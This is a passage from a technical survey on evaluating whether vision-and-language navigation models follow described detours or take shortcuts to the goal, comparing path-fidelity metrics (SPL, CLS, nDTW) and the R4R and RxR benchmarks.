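A model can fail on a detour without preferring short paths, because a longer route gives it more chances to make a mistake. A model that passes 90% of five-move routes, with the same small chance of error at every move, would pass about 86% of seven-move routes and 81% of ten-move routes. To control for this, a test can include shortest routes that are as long as the detours and have descriptions of similar length. If the model passes 86% of these and 60% of the detours, length explains little of the gap.

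Wording can matter about as much. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) compared short, direct instructions with longer descriptions of the same goal that began with a reference object. Across the robot models tested, the direct form did better by 16.2 percentage points. The two forms differed in both length and sentence structure, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the gap. In navigation, Peng and colleagues rewrote 200 instructions in four styles without changing the routes. AwareVLN succeeded in 59% of episodes with the original text and 61% to 63% with three of the rewrites, but only 50% with the fourth, which described the landmarks differently. If one person writes the ordinary instructions and another writes the detours, a gap this large between the two sets could come from the writers' styles.

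The instruction may also be unclear even to people. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored instructions for ambiguity about the route, with lower scores meaning more ambiguity. The average score was 51.7 for failed episodes and 77.3 for successful ones. They conclude that ambiguity directly makes failure more likely, but the comparison shows only a correlation. Long routes, for example, could be both harder to walk and harder to describe. A better check is to give people the same text and camera views. If they mostly walk the described route, the text is clear enough. If they don't, the item should be rewritten or dropped, whatever the model did.

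Human followers can't show whether the model recognised what it saw, though. When Wang and colleagues disturbed the camera images but left the instructions unchanged, StreamVLN's success rate fell from 57.0% to 35.3% with motion blur and to 20.1% with a swaying viewpoint. A detour through dark or cluttered rooms could lower the score in the same way. One can test for this by using part of the detour as an ordinary item. In the example building, the gallery is the shortest way from the dining room to the library. If a model walks that route correctly but takes the hall when instructed to go from the bedroom through the gallery, it can evidently navigate the gallery.

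Removing the default option also helps to distinguish inability from habit. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026), a robot arm touched the object it was told to use in 39.0% of trials, which rose to 64.4% when the object from the training task was removed from the scene. The equivalent in navigation would be to close the hall. A model that then walks the gallery is clearly able to, but the gallery is now the shortest route, so this result would not show that the model read the instruction.

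Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, try to diagnose failures automatically. Their tool compares a navigation agent's perception, memory, planning and decisions with expected outputs at each step, and assigns each failure to one of the four. When they used the expected outputs to repair failed cases, between 81.3% and 96.7% of the repairs worked. The tool would need a different standard for alternative routes, because its expected plan comes from an expert that has the whole map and finds a nearly optimal path. It would therefore count a correctly planned detour as a planning error.

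### One named shortcut and shortcut learning in general

The rule "take the shortest path to the place named in the text" predicts a specific route for every item, so a model that keeps following the described detours is not usually using that rule. Shortcut learning in general is much harder to rule out, because the model could be using any other rule that agrees with the instruction on the tested routes, including one that nobody has thought of.

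*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same criticism of how researchers usually evaluate methods for removing shortcuts. Good accuracy on data without a known shortcut mainly confirms that the model avoids that shortcut, not that it uses relevant features. Removing one shortcut can also lead a model to rely more on others, as happened in image recognition work that *MiMu* (2025) cites. A model retrained to stop preferring short paths might, for example, start relying on the length of the text.

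Each additional control still eliminates some rules that could explain a pass. A model that passes equal-length pairs, third routes and one-word edits must be using direction words at several points on the route, but it could still be ignoring every landmark. Whether ignoring landmarks counts as a shortcut depends on what the task is meant to test. Carrying out the turns in order is enough to follow "turn left, then right, then right again", but to follow "take the second door after the piano", the model also has to recognise a piano.

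## Scoring the route taken instead of the arrival

Counting a pass on an alternative route requires deciding whether the model's path matches the one described. An exact comparison works for plans made of named behaviors, but a robot in a real building never repeats a route exactly. Researchers therefore measure how close the path came to the reference route and average the result over many episodes. On some of the usual metrics, a model that ignores a detour scores higher than one that follows it.

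### Success rate and SPL

Success rate depends only on where the model stops. SPL (success weighted by path length), which dates from 2018, also depends on how far it walked. For one episode,

```
SPL = S · l / max(p, l)
```

where S is 1 if the model stops within the threshold distance of the goal and 0 otherwise, l is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and p is the length of the path the model took. The fraction is 1 for a shortest path and falls as the walk gets longer. The reference route doesn't appear in the formula at all.

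Suppose that six places form a ring, with one unit between neighbours and a success threshold of one unit:

```
A --- B --- C
|           |
F --- E --- D
```

Suppose the start is A, the goal is C, and the instruction describes the longer route A-F-E-D-C. The shortest path, A-B-C, has length 2. A model that ignores the instruction and takes the shortest path gets an SPL of 1 × 2/2 = 1. A model that follows the instruction travels 4 units and gets 1 × 2/4 = 0.5. Jain and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which an agent that heads straight for the goal has an SPL of 1.0 and one that stays close to a long, winding reference route has an SPL of 0.17.

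Setting l to the length of the reference route would not solve the problem. The model that follows the instruction would score 4/4 = 1, but the model that takes the shortest path would also score 4/max(2, 4) = 1. On a round trip, standard SPL gives zero to every model that leaves the start, because the shortest-path length l is zero.

### Coverage weighted by length score

Jain and colleagues wanted a score that depends on every place on both the robot's route and the reference route, penalizes large deviations more than small ones, and is perfect only for an exact match. An earlier measure, success weighted by edit distance, compares the two lists of moves but gives no credit for staying close to the reference route. A robot that walks right beside that route without touching it scores zero, the same as one that goes somewhere else.

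Coverage weighted by length score (CLS) scores the route taken instead of the arrival. In its formula, R is the list of places on the reference route, |R| is the number of places in R, P is the model's path, d(r, P) is the distance from place r to the nearest place on P, and t is the success threshold.

```
coverage         PC  = (1/|R|) · sum over r in R of exp(-d(r, P) / t)
expected length  EPL = PC · length(R)
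length score     LS  = EPL / (EPL + |EPL - length(P)|)
                 CLS = PC · LS
```

Coverage gives each place on the reference route a mark of 1 if the model visited it and a smaller mark the further away the model stayed, then averages the marks. The length score penalizes walks that are too long or too short. It compares the walk with the length one would expect given its coverage, so a model that covered half the route should have walked about half the distance. For the model that walks A-B-C in the ring:

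```
distances of A, F, E, D, C from the path:  0, 1, 2, 1, 0
PC  = (1 + 0.368 + 0.135 + 0.368 + 1) / 5 = 0.574
EPL = 0.574 · 4 = 2.297
LS  = 2.297 / (2.297 + |2.297 - 2|) = 0.886
CLS = 0.574 · 0.886 = 0.51
```

A score of 0.51 seems high for a model that missed all three places between the start and the goal. About 70% of its coverage comes from the start and the goal, which any model that reaches the goal exactly will visit. The length score also barely penalizes it, because low coverage reduces the expected length to almost exactly the length of the path the model took.

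CLS also ignores the order in which places are visited. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, give the example of a robot that should pick up a newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. A robot that visits the bedroom first cannot do the errand but still has perfect coverage.

### Dynamic time warping

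Ilharco and colleagues used dynamic time warping (DTW), an older method from speech processing that matches two sequences which may run at different speeds. It pairs each place on the reference route with one or more places on the model's path, and the other way round, without ever going backwards in either. The first places have to be paired with each other, and so do the last. Each pair costs the distance between its two places, and DTW is the lowest possible total cost. The normalised version, nDTW, turns this cost into a score between 0 and 1, and SDTW (success weighted by nDTW) sets the score to zero if the model did not reach the goal:

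```
nDTW = exp( -DTW(R, P) / (|R| · t) )
SDTW = S · nDTW
```

Dividing by |R| keeps long routes from scoring lower merely because they have more places, and dividing by t makes scores from large and small environments more comparable. For the model that walks A-B-C, the distances between places on the two routes are

```
                    model's path
                    A    B    C
reference   A       0    1    2
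route       F       1    2    3
            E       2    3    2
            D       3    2    1
            C       2    1    0
```

An alignment starts at the top left and ends at the bottom right, moving down, right or diagonally one cell at a time. The smallest possible total is 5, reached for example by pairing A with A, F with B, and E, D and C all with C (0 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0). So nDTW is exp(-5/5), or about 0.37. Since the model reached the goal, its SDTW is the same.

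The table adds two further models. One takes the short way to C, detects that it has not followed the instruction, then goes back to A and takes the described route. The other never moves.

| Path | Success | SPL | CLS | nDTW | SDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| A-F-E-D-C | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A-B-C-B-A-F-E-D-C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
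| A (no movement) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

### The human ratings behind nDTW

To check whether nDTW agrees with people's judgement, Ilharco and colleagues generated random paths on a slightly irregular grid of 15 by 15 points. Nine raters saw sets of five pictures, and each set paired one blue reference path with five different orange paths. The raters had to imagine that they had instructed a robot to take the blue path, and rank the pictures by the question "which of these orange paths would I prefer it to take?" There were 505 sets, or 2,525 pairs of paths.

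The researchers used 265 of these sets to compare nDTW with other measures that don't require success. For each set, they checked which measure's ranking correlated better with the human ranking. nDTW did better than CLS in 162 sets and worse in 46, with the rest tied. If the two measures were equally good, the probability of a split this uneven would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ by a sign test. On the other 240 sets, SDTW did better than SPL in 219 and worse in 17.

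This is good evidence that nDTW captures what people mean by "close to this path", and does so better than CLS. But the raters saw coloured lines on a grid, with no rooms, landmarks or written instructions. They also had to assume that the robot had been told to take the blue path, so the study can't show whether someone who gives a robot directions to a kitchen would mind if it went another way.

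### Reading a fidelity score

Path fidelity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model can score well above zero without using language. On R2R, Ilharco and colleagues ran an agent that picked each move at random. It reached the goal in only 5.1% of episodes but scored 29.0 out of 100 on CLS and 27.9 on nDTW. Its SDTW was 3.6, since most of its walks failed. Jain and colleagues' goal-trained agent had a CLS of 47.4 in unseen R2R buildings with full instructions and 26.1 with none. A CLS in the high twenties on this test is therefore no evidence that a model used its instruction.

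A model that receives no instructions can even score higher on nDTW than models that do. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (Feng, Tang et al., 2026) tested models on short movements through video games, each described by an instruction. NitroGen, a game-playing model that takes no language input, had an nDTW of 49.0. Uni-NaVid and StreamVLN, two navigation models that received the instructions, had 30.9 and 25.9. However, the navigation models got the overall direction of movement right far more often, at about 61% against NitroGen's 39.8%. The researchers had to translate the navigation models' actions into the dataset's format, which may have distorted their paths. Either way, NitroGen's higher nDTW cannot be due to better use of the instructions.

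The score also depends heavily on the threshold t. The model that walks A-B-C has an nDTW of 0.14 when t is 0.5 and 0.61 when t is 2. Feng and colleagues report the average over thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2, so their figures are not directly comparable with scores that use a single 3-metre threshold. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026), which tested a wheeled robot, uses the name nDTW for a different formula, one minus a ratio of two distances.

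The choice of reference route makes an even bigger difference. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) computes nDTW against the shortest path to the goal. This makes sense if a task names only a destination, but on a described detour it would reverse the result. In the ring, the model that ignores the instruction would score 1.00 and the one that follows it 0.19. *VLNVerse* (2025) likewise describes a high nDTW as a close match to the "optimal path". Readers should check that the reference is the described route before taking a high score as a sign that a model followed its instruction.

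Even with the right reference, these measures compare routes, not instruction steps. A robot told to take the second door might take the first, a metre earlier, and follow almost the same route. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, found a similar problem with stopping. In 100 trials, a robot using panoramic images and a laser scanner stopped within 3 metres of the goal 51% of the time. Success fell to 37% when the final position also had to match the instruction. For example, a robot told to stop once it is out of the door could stop just inside and still count as successful under the usual 3-metre rule.

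*SeqWalker* (2026) scores steps more directly, by measuring how often its navigator selects the correct part of the instruction to work on. This shows whether the model keeps its place in the text, but not whether it carries out the selected part correctly.

Fidelity scores also penalize sensible corrections. In the ring, the model that turned back and followed the whole described route has a slightly lower CLS than the one that never followed it (0.50 against 0.51). nDTW favours the model that turned back, but only by 0.08. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case. The instruction led from a kitchen through a small living area to a bedroom on the left. GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose model that the researchers had not trained for navigation, first reached another bedroom. It checked its route against the instruction, returned to the kitchen,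 crossed the living area and stopped 0.7 metres from the goal. Its nDTW was 27.5%, about what a random agent averages on R2R, and its SPL was 41.2%.

Models that behave differently can have the same mean nDTW. A model that follows the described route in half of the ring episodes and walks A-B-C in the rest has a mean of 0.68, and so might a model that always strays a little. Comparing each walk with both routes and counting the default outcomes would distinguish the two models.

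### Is a route description an order?

Researchers disagree on whether a model should follow the described route. If the description is only meant to help the model find the goal, a model that finds a better route should not lose marks, and SPL is a reasonable score. R2R's crowd workers received instructions based on this view. Wang and colleagues' survey still defines the task as maximising the chance of stopping near the target. Feng and colleagues point out that nDTW penalises valid alternative routes, so they also report the distance between the model's endpoint and the reference endpoint.

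Jain and colleagues' main argument for following the instructed route is safety. A robot that leaves the route may enter places where it isn't wanted or where it is in danger. In a search-and-rescue mission, the direct path could take it into a part of the building that is more likely to collapse. The operator may know about hazards that the robot's camera can't show. In an errand with several stops, like the newspaper example, the route is part of the task.

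Dai and colleagues want future systems to remain able to adjust their routes. Across three runs, they counted 44 walks in which GPT-6-Astra detected that it was off the route or had trouble moving, and then changed course. It reached the goal in 23 of them. The median nDTW of these successes ranged from 8.9% to 44.3% across the runs. A model trained to maximise nDTW at every step might learn not to turn back after a mistake.

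But this argument conflicts with obedience less than it seems to. In the kitchen example, the model turned back because it had compared its route with the instruction, so the correction was a form of instruction following. The two sides disagree only when a model correctly interprets the described route but takes a shorter one it has identified. Whether this is acceptable depends on why the speaker described the route. Someone who says "go through the gallery" may be avoiding a wet floor in the hall, or may not know that the hall is quicker.

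One solution is to mark which parts of the route are required. *DetourBench* (2026) does something similar for language-model agents that look up records and then act on them. It borrows SPL's comparison with the shortest successful path, but designs the task so that no path can succeed without the necessary evidence. On the ring, a model would have to pass through E. The shortest successful path would be A-F-E-D-C, so a model that followed the instruction would score 1 and a model that walked A-B-C would fail. The score would still favour shorter routes among those that meet the requirement. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which places each instruction requires.

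The dispute also affects how to interpret a failure. A model that takes the hall after an instruction to use the gallery may have ignored the description, or it may have understood it and treated it as a suggestion. Only ignoring the description counts as a shortcut. To separate the two cases, a tester can add to the instruction that the route is required, or give a reason for it, such as a wet floor. If the model then takes the gallery, it was able to use the description all along. If it still takes the hall, flexibility is no longer a good explanation.

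### What evaluations report in 2026

Many evaluations now report both kinds of score. *Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping* (2026) defines nDTW alongside success rate and SPL, and *P3Nav* (2026) adds SDTW. But success and SPL often remain the main figures. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) calls SPL the principal metric, and Wang and colleagues' survey calls it a key one. The survey also defines nDTW and SDTW but leaves out CLS. For its own robot trials, it reports success, stopping and collisions, but not path fidelity.

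That omission matters most for the ten trial instructions to go somewhere and come back. The panoramic system succeeded on none of them and a camera-only system on two. Wang and colleagues explain that the robots often passed through the target area and kept going, even when the rest of the route made sense. A fidelity score would have measured how much of the described route the robots completed.

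Dai and colleagues' main comparison of systems also leaves out nDTW, but they report it separately for GPT-6-Astra. At the higher of two reasoning settings, the model succeeded in 81.3% of episodes in a 100-episode sample of R2R-CE, with an SPL of 71.5% and an nDTW of 74.0%. In successful episodes, the median nDTW was between 90.3% and 91.0% in each of the three runs. The model stayed close to the reference routes in these episodes, but most reference routes in R2R-CE are close to the shortest path, so a destination planner that reached the goal would usually have scored well too.

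## Benchmarks built from indirect routes

Room-for-Room (R4R, 2019) and Room-Across-Room (RxR, 2020) use the same scanned buildings as R2R, but many of their reference routes are longer than the shortest path. On those routes, path fidelity can distinguish a model that follows the description from one that heads directly for the destination.

### How R4R joins two routes

Jain and colleagues made R4R from R2R without collecting any new text. They joined two R2R routes, A and B, if A ended close enough to the start of B. The new route consists of A, the shortest connection between the two, and B, and its instruction is A's text followed by B's. Each R2R route has three instructions, so a joined route usually has nine.

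In unseen buildings, R4R's joined routes average 20.2 metres, while the shortest path from start to goal averages 10.1. Some routes return to where they began, which makes the goal easier to reach by accident. An agent that moved at random succeeded in 13.8% of R4R episodes and 5.2% of R2R episodes.

The method takes little effort and produced 233,613 training items, but the joined text can be odd. In one example, "Go out the door and wait" is followed mid-instruction by "Turn around and enter the bedroom". The второй writer assumed a particular starting direction, but a robot arriving from route A may face another way. If A and B don't quite meet, the instruction doesn't describe how to get from one to the other. Some failures on R4R may therefore be caused by the way routes and instructions were joined. The 45,162 test items from unseen buildings also reuse fewer than 800 R2R routes, so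 they are far from independent.

R4R can test whether a model uses the middle of its instruction at all, but not whether it uses every step. *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021) notes that if the map is known and every route is a shortest path, choosing the goal determines the whole route. This no longer holds for a complete R4R route, but it still holds for each half. Where B starts exactly at the end of A, a planner that identifies the two destinations and takes the shortest path to each would walk the whole route correctly.

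### Rewarding the goal or the route

Jain and colleagues trained two versions of one agent on R4R. Both started by imitating the reference routes, then gradually shifted to learning from a reward. The goal-driven version received a reward at each step for getting closer to the goal, and one point for stopping near it. The fidelity-driven version was rewarded only at the end, with one point for reaching the goal and up to one more for its CLS, the path fidelity score based on coverage and length.

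At test time, each agent received the full instruction, only its last five tokens, or no text. It could always see its surroundings. The results in unseen buildings were:

| Agent | Text at test time | Mean walk | Success | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 23.6 m | 13.8% | 22.3 |
| Goal-driven | Full | 32.5 m | 28.6% | 20.4 |
| Goal-driven | Last five tokens | 29.5 m | 23.4% | 20.4 |
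| Goal-driven | None | 34.0 m | 19.0% | 17.4 |
| Fidelity-driven | Full | 28.5 m | 26.1% | 34.6 |
| Fidelity-driven | Last five tokens | 25.5 m | 18.9% | 25.3 |
| Fidelity-driven | None | 22.8 m | 15.5% | 23.0 |

Removing all but the last five tokens of the instructions lowered the fidelity-driven agent's CLS by 9.3 points but did not lower the goal-driven agent's. Jain and colleagues conclude that the goal-driven agent does not rely significantly on its instructions. This fairly describes its route, but its success rate fell from 28.6% to 19.0% without text, so the text did help it reach the goal. Substituting unrelated instructions gave results similar to those with no text, so the losses are not just a reaction to an empty input.

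The goal-driven agent didn't take the shortest path either. It walked 32.5 metres on average, when about 10 would have been enough, and its SPL was only 10.2%. It seems to have wandered until something resembled the goal. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can ignore most of a route description, but not that it defaults to the shortest path.

The goal-driven agent with full text scored lower on CLS (20.4) than both the fidelity-driven agent with no text (23.0) and random walking (22.3). The main reason is probably length, since CLS penalizes long walks. Putting the average lengths into the CLS formula gives a coverage of about 57% for the goal-driven agent, against about 51% for each of the other two. These figures are rough, because averages hide differences between episodes, but they suggest that the goal-driven agent stayed somewhat closer to the described route and scored lower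 because it walked too far.

The same problem affects the comparison between the two rewards. Jain and colleagues scored the fidelity-driven agent with the same measure they had used as its reward, so it could improve its score just by learning to walk a more suitable distance. It led the goal-driven agent by 14.2 points with full text, but it also led by 5.6 points without any text. The difference of 8.6 points is a better estimate of how much the fidelity reward improved the agent's use of the instruction.

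In buildings seen during training, cutting the text to five tokens lowered the goal-driven agent's fidelity from 40.4 to 35.1 and the fidelity-driven agent's from 55.3 to 39.3. So the finding that the earlier text made no difference to the goal-driven agent's route applies only to new buildings.

Jain and colleagues ran the same test on R2R, where the shortened text reduced both agents' CLS by a similar amount, from 47.4 to 35.1 for the goal-driven agent and from 50.9 to 35.5 for the other. When the route is the shortest path to the goal, an agent that can't find the goal also strays from the route. An agent that uses the text only to find the goal therefore appears to use it to follow the route as well, and the test reveals the difference between the two agents only on indirect routes.

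### A much smaller gap in a second study

Ilharco and colleagues repeated the comparison on R4R a few months later, with their own implementation and different rewards. Their goal-driven agent also received a reward for progress but lost a point if it failed. Their fidelity-driven agent received a reward at each step for any gain in nDTW, the measure that aligns two paths in order, and a final bonus for stopping close to the goal.

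| Study | CLS, goal-driven | CLS, fidelity-driven | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 20.4 | 34.6 | 14.2 |
| Ilharco and colleagues | 33.4 | 35.4 | 2.0 |

The fidelity-driven agents scored about the same in both studies, so nearly all the change came from the goal-driven agent. Its success rate was almost identical (28.7% against 28.6%), but its SPL was 15.0% instead of 10.2%, so its successful walks were more direct. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from how much one particular agent wandered, and may be weak evidence about goal rewards in general. The penalty for failure or some other implementation detail could have caused the difference.

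In the second study, the fidelity reward's advantage on nDTW was 3.5 points (30.4 against 26.9), slightly smaller than its 3.9-point advantage on R2R. Ilharco and colleagues didn't test shortened instructions, so it is unknown whether their goal-driven agent used the middle of the text. Its higher CLS doesn't settle this, because avoiding long detours of its own would also raise the score.

*BabyWalk* (2020) extended the idea to longer joined routes, in datasets called R6R and R8R. On these datasets and R4R, an agent with a goal reward achieved a better SPL than *BabyWalk*'s own agent, which otherwise did better. One would expect this, since SPL penalizes the described detour. The choice of fidelity measure also mattered more on longer routes. For *BabyWalk*'s agent with its preferred way of splitting instructions, CLS fell only from 50.4 on R2R to 47.2 on R6R, while nDTW fell from 50.0 to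 32.7. This may be partly because CLS ignores order, and an agent on a long route has more chances to visit the right places in the wrong order.

### Room-Across-Room

Ku and colleagues wanted indirect routes that people would describe as one walk. They set four criteria for RxR:

- Path lengths should vary widely, so that an agent can't rely on a typical length.
- Paths may approach the goal indirectly, so that an agent can't simply head straight for it.
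- Paths should be natural to describe and follow, without cycles or constant changes of direction.
- Together, the paths should cover the viewpoints in each building evenly, so that the instructions refer to many different objects.

To sample routes, they first listed sequences of up to five connected rooms, with no room repeated and at most two floors. For each sequence, they then picked a start in the first room and a goal in the last, and computed the shortest path that visited the rooms in that order. In the building with the hall and the gallery, the sequence "bedroom, hall, library" gives the five-move route. The sequence "bedroom, hall, dining room, gallery, library" rules out going directly from the hall to the library, so the shortest remaining path is the seven-move route through the gallery.

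They then built the dataset by repeatedly adding the candidate with the lowest value of

```
shortest distance / route length  +  mean number of earlier uses of its points
```

The first part is 1 for the hall route and 10/14, or about 0.71, for the gallery route. If earlier routes have used the points on both equally often, the formula selects the gallery route. But if the gallery's points average half a use more, it selects the hall route, even though that is the shortest path. The formula favours indirect routes only mildly, so many shortest paths remain.

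RxR has 16,522 paths averaging 14.9 metres, compared with 9.4 metres in R2R. In RxR, 44.5% of paths are not the shortest route to their goal, and the average path is 27.4% longer than the shortest route. If that average includes the paths that are already shortest, the indirect ones must be about 62% longer than necessary. R4R's are about 100% longer.

RxR's annotators walked each path in a simulator while describing it aloud in English, Hindi or Telugu, and then transcribed their recordings. The instructions average 78 words, against 29 in R2R. Other annotators who tried to follow the recordings reached the goal 93.9% of the time, so people can evidently follow most of the descriptions. The figure is somewhat inflated, because Ku and colleagues gave an instruction to a second person when the first person failed. If both people failed, the researchers collected a new instruction and kept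 the most successful attempt.

Three simple comparisons show how much less an agent gains on RxR from knowing only how the route begins. The trained agent in the table learned from both datasets, and its RxR scores are for English instructions.

| Agent | R2R success | R2R nDTW | RxR success | RxR nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction, then straight on | 8.2% | 28.3 | 8.0% | 16.3 |
| Correct first step, then straight on | 27.2% | 52.6 | 13.7% | 25.9 |
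| Trained agent with full instruction | 37.8% | 52.3 | 22.5% | 38.8 |

A policy that took one correct step and then walked straight ahead matched the trained agent's path fidelity on R2R, but was 13 points behind on RxR. A high score on RxR is therefore better evidence than the same score on R2R that an agent isn't just following the first turn of its instruction.

Ku and colleagues also trained an agent without any language. It succeeded in 7.8% of episodes, about the same as random movement, so images and movement habits alone seem to help very little on RxR. But this result can't rule out a destination planner, because removing the text also removes the destination.

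### More than half the routes are still direct

Descriptions of RxR often don't make clear that it mixes shortest paths with indirect ones. *PRET* (2024), which introduces a navigation method, describes RxR's paths as "not the shortest possible routes", although 55.5% of them are. Wang and colleagues' survey says that R2R is biased toward shortest paths and that R4R's paths are twisted, but it describes RxR by its languages and recorded camera movements.

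Averaging over direct and indirect routes can hide a complete failure on the indirect ones. Suppose a model takes the shortest path to every goal and scores 100 on the direct routes and 40 on the indirect routes. Its mean nDTW is 0.555 × 100 + 0.445 × 40, or about 73. A model that scores 73 on both kinds has the same average, but its higher score on the indirect routes suggests that it used the descriptions to choose its way.

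An evaluation should therefore report results on direct and indirect routes separately, and compare the indirect routes with direct ones of similar length. RxR has no route pairs, but evaluators can use the building's graph to compute the shortest path for every episode and count how often the model took it instead of the described detour.

RxR's indirect routes are also simpler in structure than their long descriptions suggest. Every RxR path is the shortest one between its start and goal through its sequence of rooms, so a model with the map can reconstruct the whole route after extracting only the list of rooms and the place to stop in the last one. Such a model would still be following the route in an important sense, but it wouldn't be using the landmarks described along the way, such as sofas and paintings.

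### GPT-6-Astra on nearly direct routes

In a September 2026 test on R2R-CE, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-6-Astra a single forward camera, with no map or depth sensor, and let it decide when to look, move and stop. Each episode allowed up to 500 small actions. In three runs of the same 100 episodes at the higher reasoning setting, the model succeeded in 79, 81 and 84, an average of 81.3%. Its median nDTW in successful episodes was 90% to 91%.

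R2R-CE contains few detours, so these scores can't show what GPT-6-Astra would do if the instruction described one. An agent that searched for the final landmark without a map would often enter wrong rooms and have to come back, but at least half of the successful walks involved little such backtracking. So the description probably helped the model find the direct way, although general knowledge of how houses are laid out could also have contributed.

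Some results show that the model responds to particular words. On 14 tasks that identified a target by its order or position, such as the second room or the rightmost doorway, the success rate averaged 95.2%. A doorway cannot be identified as the second one by its appearance alone, so the model must have used more than a picture of the goal. However, such a phrase can describe either the destination or a step along the way.

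Across the three runs, 22 of the 244 successes had an nDTW below 50%, so the model can reach the goal without staying near the reference route. On R2R-CE, a low nDTW more often means that the model walked too far than that it took a shortcut, because a shortest-path walk usually resembles the reference route and scores well. In the episode where the model entered the wrong bedroom and returned to the kitchen, its SPL of 41.2% implies a walk about 2.4 times as long as the shortest path.

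At least 12 of the 22 were probably corrections of this kind. In every run, the successes in which the model had changed course had a median nDTW below 50%, so at least half of them must be among the 22. The rest of the 22 could include shortcuts on the few R2R-CE routes that are indirect. A shortcut would have a low nDTW but a high SPL, whereas wandering lowers both.

Some failures look more like a search for the destination. One instruction led to a living area with a fireplace and two white sofas, next to a dining room. In one run, GPT-6-Astra stopped in front of a fireplace and pale seating 14.5 metres from the goal and reported that it had arrived. It succeeded in the other two runs. A model that was following the steps but got lost could make the same mistake, so this case doesn't show that GPT-6-Astra was ignoring the route.

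Running the model in a different system changed its success rate far more than its path fidelity. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (Dai, Wu and Zhu, 2026) tested the model on half of the same episodes, with separate calls for planning, moving and checking arrival, and a limit of 100 actions. The model succeeded in 52.0% of episodes with an nDTW of 70.8%, compared with 75.7% and 70.5% in the earlier system at the same medium reasoning setting. In the newer system, 29 of the 50 walks ended only because the actions ran out, and 21 of these failed. A low success rate can therefore reflect trouble finishing a walk more than trouble following the route.

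Dai and colleagues could not find out whether OpenAI had included navigation data in GPT-6-Astra's training, or how much, so it is also hard to predict from that training whether the model tends to take the shortest path.

### Current results on RxR

In October 2026, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested GPT-6-Astra on 100 English episodes of RxR-CE, the version of RxR in continuous space. Before the test, the model studied examples from other buildings and wrote itself notes on strategy, landmarks and stopping. It succeeded in 82% of episodes, compared with 80% on R2R-CE under the same conditions. RxR-CE's longer and less direct routes therefore caused no obvious drop, although the two samples are small and their instructions differ.

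The table below compares this result with those of several trained systems. *PoseVLN* (2026) reports its own scores, and the others come from the October comparison. The trained systems were not tested on the same 100 episodes, and their cameras differ.

| System | Success | SPL | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 82.0% | 65.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 76.5% | 65.7% | 72.5% |
| LightNav-0 | 73.6% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
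| Image2Nav | 70.7% | 59.1% | 71.8% |
| SEDualVLN | 63.9% | 52.4% | 72.8% |
| PoseVLN | 62.0% | 53.5% | 70.5% |

With ten times as many actions, GPT-6-Astra reached 90% success and an nDTW of 83.0%. These figures favour the model, because the testers extended only the failed episodes and kept the better value of each measure. Ku and colleagues' English-speaking followers reached 90.4% success and an nDTW of 77.7%, though they moved between fixed points on the original graph. Trained models have also improved on the graph version. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) reports 74.5% success in unseen buildings.

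None of these results separates direct from indirect routes. If the 100 English episodes contain RxR's usual mixture of the two, GPT-6-Astra must have averaged at least 50 on the indirect routes, even if it scored 100 on the direct ones. If it scored 90 on the direct routes, it averaged about 63 on the indirect ones. Both averages are higher than the 37 that a model scores by ignoring the detour in the ring of six places, but skipping a milder detour can score well above 37. The testers matched their sample to the full dataset on instruction length and path length, but not on whether the routes were direct. They published the episode numbers, so anyone with the recorded walks can score the two kinds of route separately.

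On RxR, a model's SPL can be lower than its success rate because the instructions often ask for detours. The October comparison notes this gap for GPT-6-Astra and takes it as a sign that successful walks can involve detours. With indirect routes about 62% longer than necessary, a model that walked every route exactly as described would have an SPL of roughly 83%, or somewhat more because the excess varies between routes. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful walks, which is 80% for GPT-6-Astra. This is close to the figure expected from a model that follows the descriptions, although a mixture of shortcuts and wandering could also produce it.

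The same calculation gives 88% for LightNav-0 and 82% for SEDualVLN. LightNav-0 reached the goal more often and took more direct paths, yet its nDTW was 5.4 points lower. This could happen if LightNav-0 took shortcuts on some of the indirect routes, or if it succeeded mostly on the direct routes and went far astray on the rest. Only separate scores for direct and indirect routes could show which explanation is right.

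*Language-Aligned Waypoint (LAW) Supervision for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* provides a model for such an analysis, though it used R2R-CE. It grouped episodes by how closely the reference route resembled the shortest path and compared two versions of an agent, one trained to head for the goal and one trained to return to the reference route. The second version had the higher nDTW overall, 54 against 50 in unseen buildings, and its advantage was greatest where the reference route differed most from the shortest path. Only about 6% of R2R-CE's routes are clearly indirect, so the comparison on those routes rests on few episodes. RxR has enough indirect routes to make the comparison much more precise.

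## Removing, shortening or corrupting the instruction

An evaluator can also keep the routes the same and change the instruction. If a model still reaches the goal after its instruction is deleted, habit and the surroundings were enough to get it there. In the building with the hall and the gallery, deleting the hall instruction makes no difference to the habit walker, which never used it. The step follower, the first-turn reader and the destination planner all lose words they relied on. The test can therefore identify a habit walker, but it can't distinguish a destination planner from a step follower.

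### Training without text, or removing it later

Some researchers train a model without language from the start. Others train it normally and take the text away only at test time.

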